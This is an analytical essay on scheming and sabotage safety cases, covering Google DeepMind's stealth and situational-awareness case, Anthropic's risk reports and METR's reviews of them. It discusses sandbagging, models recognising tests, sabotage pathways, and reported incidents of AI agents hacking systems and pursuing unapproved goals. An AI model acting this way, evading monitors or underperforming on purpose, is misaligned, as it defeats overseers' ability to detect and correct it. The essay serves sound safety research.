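The researchers tested stealth with five challenges and situational awareness with eleven. The stealth challenges cover skills such as hiding evidence, getting past a monitor and influencing a person's decision. Most of the awareness challenges check whether a model notices and changes something in its own set-up that is limiting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two stealth challenges and two awareness challenges, according to its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

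These scores are low but not zero, so the inability premise depends on where the researchers set the pass thresholds. They described these thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human scores used for comparison "with a pinch of salt".

They were similarly open about other weaknesses. Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters for the case, and Google DeepMind had already noted ten of them. Five of those ten challenge the comparison with employees:

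- A model may be so good at something, such as coding, that reviewers cannot follow what it does.
- It may act faster than people can respond.
- It may have many more opportunities to cause harm than a person has, and so need less stealth.
- Reviewers may check AI-written code less carefully because there is so much of it.
- A company may save money by overseeing AI systems less closely than it oversees staff.

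The other five concern the tests. Both sets may be too hard or too specific to reveal the skills that matter in real use. A low score on either may mean that the researchers did not draw out the model's full ability, or that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The human scores came from very few people.

Phuong and colleagues still expected the safety case to hold in the near future. They did not estimate how likely any of these doubts was to be correct, or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable. None of the ten doubts is about whether severe harm requires situational awareness, although that claim is half of the threat premise.

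### How the review worked

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified what the main claim meant before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no access to internal evidence, unlike METR when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, had developed with John Rushby. It builds on the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation and aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. An author must justify every step by explaining why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. If a step relies on a general method, the author states the conditions under which the method works, and a reviewer checks whether they hold. Reviewers also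 search the whole argument for defeaters, and the author must answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is acceptable.

Google DeepMind claims that the stealth tests reflect the skills a model would need for real scheming, and offers the tests as evidence. Under Assurance 2.0, it would also have to explain why a model that fails these particular tests would fail at sabotage inside a company. Without that explanation, readers have to supply the most doubtful part of the argument.

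Reviewers who follow Assurance 2.0 also build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues built three. In one they dispute the tests, in another they dispute the reliance on human oversight, and in the third they argue that tests of a product are never enough without evidence about the organisation that makes it.

The method's own contribution is hard to judge. Before the structured work began, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The pooled notes already contained many of the problems the team later developed. The structure probably made the criticism more thorough and easier to check, but a few experienced readers might have found much of it in an afternoon. Bloomfield also had an obvious interest in showing that the method works.

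### What the case left unstated

The most useful findings concern things that a reader of the case cannot work out.

| What was unclear | Possible readings | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The system | The model alone, or the model with its memory, tools and supporting software | Memory and tools can supply knowledge and abilities that the model lacks in a test |
| The setting | Google DeepMind's own staff, or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees | Google runs Android, Chrome, Search and a large cloud business |
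| The harm | Anything from a costly outage to human extinction | A model may be able to cause one and not the other |
| The duration | "Immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit | A new model may gain the missing skills sooner |
| The decision | Approval of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or none, if the case was purely research | A release decision needs much stronger evidence |

The reviewers drew their own model of an AI agent at work in a company. It had eleven components, including the people who assign and approve tasks, the agent's memory, its access permissions and the logs of what it does. Google DeepMind's tests mainly examined one component, the language model. An agent that would never have worked out its company's network layout on its own could still find it described in its prompt or memory.

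The missing time limit is awkward because Google DeepMind is trying to build the skills that the case relies on its models lacking. Customers want agents that understand their surroundings, plan ahead and anticipate what people think. These skills help with ordinary work but could also help with scheming. The case therefore needs particularly clear signs of when its assumption no longer holds. The reviewers asked for explicit triggers that would force the company to reassess the case, such as a jump in test scores or a change in how it uses the model.

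Shah and colleagues described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left the threshold for society to decide, so the reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, had to set their own. They counted harm as severe if a single incident caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They took these figures from a New York law on frontier AI and a British government scale for assessing risks.

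Some of this criticism is harsh if Phuong and colleagues meant the case as research. Their diagram refers to "model X" in "deployment Y", which suggests a template for a developer to fill in later. The reviewers acknowledge that they judged the case by the standards for a real deployment decision without knowing whether it had been used in one. But Google cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public document that describes the model and its safety tests. A reader could easily have taken the case as part of the reason for releasing the model.

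### Whether severe harm needs both skills

Barrett and colleagues argue that a model may need only stealth or awareness, not both, to do harm. A stealthy model could do harm with little awareness if its prompt supplied the information it needed. A model that was aware but not very stealthy might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or might not need to hide anything if the people around it supported what it was doing. The tests must show different things depending on which of these possibilities is real.

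| If severe harm requires | The tests must show that the model |
|---|---|
| Both stealth and awareness | Lacks at least one |
| Stealth, because the setting supplies the awareness | Lacks stealth |
| Awareness, because nobody is watching closely | Lacks awareness |
| Either skill, without the other | Lacks both |
| Neither skill | The tests cannot establish safety |

The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show the model lacks both skills. This would make the case sturdier but harder to support. In the earlier example, researchers could be 98 percent sure that a model lacked at least one skill, but only 72 percent sure (0.9 × 0.8) that it lacked both.

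The last row of the table is a real possibility. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding agent broad access to important systems. The agent proposes a change that looks reasonable and passes automatic checks, a colleague approves it, and the change later causes a widespread outage. The agent doesn't need stealth or awareness to cause this harm. Because it isn't scheming, the scenario counts against the claim in Google DeepMind's diagram that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but not against the narrower claim in the paper's text.

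### Accidents as counterexamples

The safety case supports its comparison with employees with the claim that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and gave the most weight to two.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put UK losses alone at $2 billion or more, citing a forecast of up to £2.3 billion. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop someone with privileged access from making a harmful change.

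Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, and they report no casualties, so it isn't a counterexample to the claim. CrowdStrike's update did cause severe harm by their definition, so the claim is false as written.

Both events were accidents, however, and the threat premise is about deliberate harm. A saboteur has to find a flaw that will pass the checks, do serious damage and look like an honest mistake afterwards, which takes more skill than making one. Companies also release a great many updates, and a rare disaster among them does not show that someone could cause one on purpose. Google DeepMind could fix its claim by adding the word "deliberately".

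The reviewers mention a third case only briefly, in an appendix, although it is a better test of the repaired claim. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion when it closed positions that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up without authorisation and hidden behind fictitious trades. Kerviel wanted to make money rather than damage the bank, but he concealed the positions deliberately and the loss was far above the threshold. He had worked in the department that processed trades and knew how the controls worked, so the case fits the view that a schemer needs situational awareness. It fits the requirement for top human-level stealth less well, because the bank's controls raised repeated queries and Kerviel got past them with false explanations.

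*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) describes more recent incidents in which AI systems pursued goals that their supervisors would not have approved, such as hacking other companies. The systems hid very little and left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning and in logs. Hacking a company is not in itself severe harm, but these incidents resemble scheming much more closely than a faulty update does, because the AI systems chose the actions themselves.

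Noticing a problem may not be enough to prevent harm. In one incident that Rein links to, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Knight Capital lost its money in less than a third of that time. Google DeepMind had listed speed among the defeaters for its own safety case, and a model that acts quickly enough can do harm without being stealthy.

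### How much the tests prove

Barrett and colleagues also assessed how strongly the test results support the inability premise by comparing how likely the results would be if the model lacked each skill with how likely they would be if it had it. For both skills, they found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot reliably do what the tests measure, but only weak evidence that it lacks the skill in real use.

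The main reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness challenges are variations on the same task, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. To illustrate, suppose a model without awareness fails every test, while a model with awareness fails each test half the time, perhaps because it gives up too early. Eleven failures on unrelated tests would then be 2,048 times as likely if the model lacked awareness, but three failures would be only 8 times as likely. The real calculation would be less clear-cut because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the challenges.

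The stealth results are also uneven. The reviewers think two of the five challenges support the case and two others count slightly against it. In one of these, models influenced people's decisions between 35 and 56 percent of the time without being detected. The reviewers didn't publish numerical ratios for any of this because the inputs would have been too subjective. The two members who did the work found it a useful discipline but could not use its results directly.

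In other industries, engineers who build systems that could cause severe harm may have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. The reviewers' most demanding objection is that testing a system from the outside can never establish this. After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so establishing a rate of one in a billion would take about three billion trials.

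This standard suits components that fail at random better than it suits skills. Someone who cannot speak Finnish will fail a Finnish exam every time, and an examiner can learn this without billions of attempts. But the examiner does need to know that the candidate is trying. Google DeepMind's case includes no method for ruling out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which seems a more serious gap than the number of trials.

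### Test awareness in late 2026

A model that recognises tests is a problem for both halves of this evidence, because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness and gives the model an opportunity to underperform. Google DeepMind's later results, reported in November 2025, were only a slight warning sign. Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges.

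The evidence from newer models is much stronger. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

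The 96 percent rate of suspicion covers only tests, so it does not by itself show that the model can tell tests from real work. If the model also suspected a test in 90 percent of real tasks, its suspicion would barely help it distinguish the two, but if that rate were 5 percent, its suspicion would be strong evidence of a test. The safety case also concerned awareness that a model can use to get around restrictions, which requires much more than a passing thought about evaluators. Gemini 4 Argon's score on Google DeepMind's own challenges would measure that awareness more directly than a remark in its reasoning.

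*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that Gemini models usually behave more safely when they recognise an evaluation, but that this recognition occasionally leads them to misbehave. The models misbehaved in around 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 percent when the auditing system tried harder to provoke them. Gemini 3 models showed notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5 models. These tests measure how inclined a model is to misbehave, which the safety case set aside.

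None of this shows that the case was wrong about Gemini 2.5 Pro, since it covered only that model and its immediate successors. But a developer reusing the argument for a frontier model of late 2026 could not safely rely on the model's lack of awareness, so the inability premise would depend entirely on its lack of stealth. In October 2026 Rein still thought that AI systems were relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, which gives the premise some support. But Google DeepMind's threshold for stealth depends on the doubtful comparison with employees, and AISI's findings suggest that monitoring is getting harder.

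### Nimrod and paper safety

Engineers have long known that a safety case can look thorough and still miss the danger. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, and the Ministry of Defence had accepted it.

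The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found this danger and prevented the loss. But the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and writing the safety case became a paperwork exercise. The finished case left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave warned that military safety cases had created a culture that put "paper safety" ahead of real safety.

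Feakins and colleagues worry that AI developers, who mostly write safety cases for finished models, could make the same mistake. They want a safety case to draw on decisions that developers make before and during training. For example, a developer might change the training data to limit dangerous knowledge, or reject a better-performing design whose reasoning people cannot read. Google DeepMind's case, as the reviewers describe it, relies on tests of the finished model and not on any such decision.

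Feakins and colleagues add that this weakens the reason for using safety cases at all. AI researchers justify the method by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. If they leave out the practices behind that record, it no longer supports what they are doing. Ryan Greenblatt has separately argued that AI safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that collecting evidence about risks throughout development is what a proper safety case is for.

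The Nimrod supports their argument about timing, because BAE Systems wrote the aircraft's safety case decades after it entered service, when nobody was likely to conclude that it should never have flown. It also weakens their argument a little, because the people who wrote and accepted that case worked in an industry with long experience of safety engineering and still ended up with paper safety. Adopting that industry's methods more fully may not protect AI developers from the same failure if everyone involved already believes the model is safe.

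Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases", which would focus attention on what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues criticise Clymer and colleagues for reviving the idea, pointing out that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected it. Barrett and colleagues achieve something similar by using outside reviewers, who start by trying to show that the system is unsafe and don't have to meet a release date or worry about disappointing colleagues.

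### What changed at Google DeepMind

It is unclear whether any decision in 2025 depended on the safety case. Phuong and colleagues published their paper in May, after Google had released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. That September, version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's policy for handling severe risks, described its approach to misalignment as exploratory and included no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The company said the same when it repeated the tests on Gemini 3 Pro. High scores might well have caused alarm, but the company had published no rule for how it would respond to them.

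Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review, but it changed its policy at about the same time. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, introduced a formal level for stealth and situational awareness. When a model reaches that level, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases the model or uses it internally in high-risk ways. It can judge the risk acceptable either because its safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous.

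The review is dated ten days later. The reviewers had offered the company a draft, so they may have had some influence on the new version, but it also changed the rules for other risks, and nothing shows what prompted this part.

The new rule addresses one of the reviewers' complaints by connecting the two skills to a decision. However, it lets the company decide what counts as acceptable, and it requires a safety case only for models that reach a higher set of thresholds. Phuong and colleagues could avoid the question of Gemini's goals by arguing that it lacked the skills to do severe harm. Under the new rule, once a model has those skills, the company will instead need evidence that its safeguards would stop a scheming model, or that the model is not inclined to scheme.

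## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Google DeepMind wrote its scheming case for one model and its immediate successors. Anthropic has published a series of such arguments since 2025, and METR has reviewed them externally. Each time, Anthropic concluded that the risk was low or very low, but its reasons changed as its models became more capable.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

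In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take misaligned actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It called this sabotage risk and judged it "very low, but not completely negligible". No decision depended on this judgment, because Opus 4 was below the capability level at which Anthropic expected to need such a report. Anthropic wrote the report as practice for later models.

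The argument starts from three claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone asks it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next, though it may still misbehave badly in rare, isolated cases.

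The first two claims are about capability and the third is about alignment. Part of the evidence for the second claim came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have produced noticeably better results.

Anthropic then described nine pathways to catastrophe and rated how much reassurance it had on each.

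| Pathway | How often the model must misbehave | Complexity of the actions | Reassurance from the model's apparent goals | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Often | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety projects | Rarely | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security flaws for later models | Rarely | High | Moderate | Moderate |
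| Corrupting later models' training data | Sometimes | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
| Leaking company secrets | Rarely | Low | Moderate | Weak |
| Escaping and operating independently | Rarely | High | Moderate | Strong |
| Running without permission inside Anthropic | Sometimes | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another large developer | Varies | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
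| Steering decisions in a major government | Often | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |

Complex plans are hard for a model that makes frequent mistakes, and repeated sabotage would require the stable goals that Opus 4 seemed to lack. Repetition also makes a model easier to catch. If each harmful action had an independent 5 percent chance of being detected (an invented figure), a model that needed 100 such actions would go undetected only 0.6 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for a model that needed just one.

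Leaking secrets takes a single simple action, so Anthropic considered it the least well-mitigated pathway, though also one of the least likely to lead to catastrophe. In a test with 11 invented scenarios, Opus 4 leaked nothing in 110 runs. Even if the scenarios were realistic, that result would be compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 2.7 percent.

Anthropic rated neither the model's goals nor monitoring as strong reassurance on five of the nine pathways. Its conclusion therefore depended heavily on the limits of the model's capabilities, more than the ratings suggest. Anthropic listed these limits separately only where they directly prevented the harm, but they were also why it trusted fairly simple monitoring and alignment tests, since a more capable model might be able to undermine both.

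The most useful part of the report is its closing table, which lists 13 claims that the report's argument depends on and an example of what would cast doubt on each. For instance, the claim that people can see what the model is doing would be in doubt if fewer than 25 technical staff had a meaningful view of a risky deployment. The claim that progress is gradual would be in doubt if a new model had at least five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor. These examples are close to what Dewar calls signposts.

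Anthropic applied the list to its own models and found that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, both of which it had already released when it finished the report in October 2025. Readers could see from the list exactly where the argument no longer applied, but the list did not require Anthropic to wait for a new argument before releasing a new model.

### What writing the pilot took

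Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025) that the company had originally planned a different report. It would have made three largely independent arguments, namely that the model was too weak to cause a catastrophe, that it had no tendency to try, and that the company would stop it if it did try.

If each argument had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, all three would fail only once in a thousand cases. But none was good enough on its own. Without monitoring, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Bowman was fairly convinced that they had no hidden malign intentions, but could not rule out rare lapses. No frontier company had all the infrastructure needed to make a compelling argument based on monitoring and control.

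The finished report therefore used a few dozen smaller claims that supported one another. Anthropic warned that the risk could rise substantially if its capability findings, its alignment findings or its safeguards were much weaker. If the argument had needed all three to hold, the same invented numbers would give it only a 73 percent chance of being sound. The real argument lies between these extremes, since some pathways needed less support than others.

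The work took about six months, and Bowman's team spent most of the last several months gathering information. The team talked to hundreds of people to answer questions such as who would notice if a model did something strange, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Anthropic had spent more than two years on safety cases for misalignment, including detailed ones for hypothetical models, but Bowman found that working with a real deployment greatly changed the team's focus. For example, the assessment of two or three of the pathways turned out to depend on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking.

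Bowman preferred the term "risk report" to "safety case" because in other industries a safety case implies decades of failure statistics and a level of rigour that AI safety has not reached.

### METR's review of the pilot

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low. It fully accepted the first of Anthropic's three claims and mostly accepted the other two. It disagreed mainly about misaligned reasoning simple enough to be "instinctual". For instance, a model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks barely applied to such simple ones, so METR thought Anthropic was overconfident about its alignment tests. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was so limited.

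METR also found it hard to tell which evidence the conclusion depended on. Anthropic supported its second claim with general capability limits, experience with earlier models and special tests, but did not rank them, so a reader could not tell what would follow if one of the three were wrong.

METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that it expected the risk report to rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one and explain why. One was that training had not penalised the model for reasoning openly about misbehaviour. Such penalties can teach a model to disguise its reasoning.

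Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of such pressure on Opus 4's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The doubt about this explicit assumption came to light because the assumption was specific and an outsider followed up on the answer.

METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or directly verify the company's estimates of how much the models had scaled up. To check for misrepresentation, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but it had completed only one interview by publication. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication and made no changes. Over successive drafts, METR's list shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because Anthropic addressed the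 earlier issues.

### How the premises changed in 2026

The next major version, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and no longer put limited capability first. According to METR's summary (2026), the first claim was that any model Anthropic trained in the near future under its current practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals. The second was that the alignment assessment had found no sign of such goals. The report now cited the model's limited reliability under the third claim, as a reason to think that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment.

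Anthropic's case had thus moved from what the model could do towards what it was inclined to do, but capability still supported the alignment evidence from below. Suppose that one model in ten trained this way has a severe hidden flaw in its goals, and that tests would expose the flaw 80 percent of the time. All the numbers here are invented. After a clean result, the chance of a flaw falls to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.02

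Now suppose that a more capable model recognises most of the tests and behaves well in them, so that they would expose the flaw only 10 percent of the time. The same clean result then leaves a chance of

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) ≈ 0.09

This is barely below the original 10 percent. The test results look identical in both cases, so Anthropic has to know the model's capabilities before it can judge how much evidence a clean result provides.

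Later in February, Anthropic published the first of its broader risk reports, which assess misalignment alongside other dangers such as automated research. Its second, a 186-page report published in August, covered the models it had by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. The first is about capability, as in 2025, but is narrower. Anthropic no longer relied on its models being bad at long tasks, and claimed only that they were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious damage unnoticed.

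In its argument about alignment, Anthropic separated misalignment it knows about from two kinds it might have missed: pervasive misalignment, and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considered unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It gave four reasons, but judged that none was enough on its own to support a stronger claim than "unlikely". Together they can justify greater confidence only if they don't share a flaw. For example, if a model could recognise tests, both the latest assessment and the clean results of earlier models would be less reassuring.

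Monitoring and other safeguards had a clearer role than in the pilot. Anthropic thought they were likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from a model that was misaligned throughout. For that worst case, the conclusion relied mostly on the claim that no such model existed.

Anthropic also listed four limitations. Its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or might recognise tests more often. Their abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating.

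### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the reasons

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions throughout 2026 but became more critical of the arguments for them. The clearest example is its review of a section of Anthropic's broader February report on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. Anthropic had concluded, partly based on a survey of employees who used the models, that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

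METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed only because its own tests, and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

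The October review of the August report reached a similar verdict on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

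That last doubt is the most serious, because if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model, the report is weak evidence that this one is safe. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The shared conclusion is enough for judging whether the July models were safe, but the reasons behind it matter for the next model. Good safeguards and alignment methods might still work on a somewhat more capable model, but if a model is safe because it is weak, its safety is almost no evidence that a stronger successor will be safe. Anthropic itself had warned in 2025 that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of its alignment tests and safeguards. In METR's view, improving capabilities were therefore weakening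 the main reason for thinking the risk was low, and Anthropic had not yet shown that its other reasons could replace it.

The October review was fairly light. The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto or redact their text, though it redacted nothing and they did not change their conclusions. Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over METR's published risk analysis.

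### The pace of research in the August report

METR used greater access to examine Anthropic's claims about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled. In its public August report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

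A threshold is useful only if a company reports candidly when it may have reached it. The public wording was compatible with the estimate but hid how close the estimate was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

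On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and that what it had observed in current models was not enough to justify the decision. The dates alone do not show that the review prompted the announcement.

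### Whether safety cases harm judgement

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research researcher who doubted that partial interpretability would be useful, has a more basic objection to safety cases. They are written to argue that a system is safe, and people who argue for a set conclusion tend to collect support for it and explain away contrary evidence. In time they may convince themselves. He would rather have developers analyse the risk and produce evidence that outsiders can understand, above all evidence of danger.

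Anthropic's mistakes lend this some support, since its first answer about training pressure, its handling of the missing survey response and its public wording on acceleration all seem to have erred on the reassuring side. But three errors are a small sample, and reviewers look harder for overconfidence than for excessive caution. Anthropic also raised its misalignment rating in August when it could have defended the old one, which a company determined to reach a fixed conclusion would not have done.

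One reply is to have someone else argue against the case. For the pilot, Anthropic's internal Alignment Stress-Testing Team had the same information as the authors and wrote a critique. According to Bowman, it disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case went further by building structured counter-arguments. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to be built up throughout development, which is also fairly close to what Greenblatt asks for. Bowman's experience suggests that an author with a conclusion in mind can still learn something inconvenient, as the team did about file permissions.

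Outsiders can also investigate the risk without starting from a developer's argument. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR, argues for more of them in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and would prefer third parties to test hypotheses about risk as scientists do and publish the evidence. Readers could then form their own views, rival companies could copy what works, and outsiders could judge whether the evaluators are any good.

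This concedes much of Greenblatt's point, but it depends on companies' permission to publish, as Anthropic showed when it heavily redacted METR's November assessment.

Greenblatt also doubts that companies would act on a failed safety case. Even with very favourable evidence, Greenblatt could imagine still seeing a 3 percent chance that a highly capable model was scheming. To bring total existential risk down to 0.25 percent, Greenblatt's example of an acceptable level, a company would need further safeguards that cut the risk about twelvefold. Greenblatt put the chance of companies managing this at less than 20 percent if AI that outperforms top human experts arrives within four years, and thought no company that failed was likely to hold back unilaterally as a result.

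Some of the tests that researchers build for safety cases would therefore be of little use, because a bad result would not change anyone's plans, even though a good one would support the case. Greenblatt advises people who disagree to write down beforehand what evidence would change their minds. Anthropic's table of 13 load-bearing claims partly does this by specifying what would make the report out of date. But the usual consequence is more investigation or a new report, and no entry commits Anthropic to withdraw a model or delay a release.

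### What the written premises changed

The best example of a decision tied to a written premise is Anthropic's move away from putting pressure on written reasoning when it trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic explained in the pilot that it did this so that it could rely on that reasoning somewhat more. METR had recommended the same thing, but Anthropic does not say that METR's advice came first.

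Anthropic did not keep this premise secure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several failures that the company disclosed in August 2026. One was that it had exposed models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot", in Mowshowitz's words. Another was that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the failures, but these two concern conditions that its safety argument depended on.

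There is less evidence on safeguards. In the talk, Bowman said that Anthropic should act on the file permissions problem, and that the exercise had shown how an interpretability method the company had not prioritised could strengthen the argument. He did not say whether Anthropic had fixed the permissions problem or funded work on the method.

Anthropic has clearly changed a risk rating because a premise failed. In the August report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help prevent misuse of its models, which it had not noticed at the time. According to ai.rud.is, the company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to a less favourable one. The revision came too late to affect how it deployed models during those eleven months.

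Larger changes followed incidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company changed some of its safeguards within a month. Cotra notes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. Both companies would have had good reason to do this even without risk reports.

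But the incidents do bear on the reports' premises. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, in which Anthropic found a fourth incident in August. That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and happened in January, before Anthropic published its sabotage report on the model. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

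The incident took place in a test environment built by an outside partner, so it does not directly measure how well Anthropic monitors ordinary use. But it weakens any argument that relies on nobody having seen a serious incident. METR had advised Anthropic in 2025 to put more effort into finding and documenting incidents for this reason.

No launch appears to have changed because a premise in a risk report failed. Anthropic finished the pilot report five months after it released Opus 4, so the report could not have affected that launch. The company's rules have also become less strict. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a criticism by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, that the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei replied that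 the company needed the flexibility.

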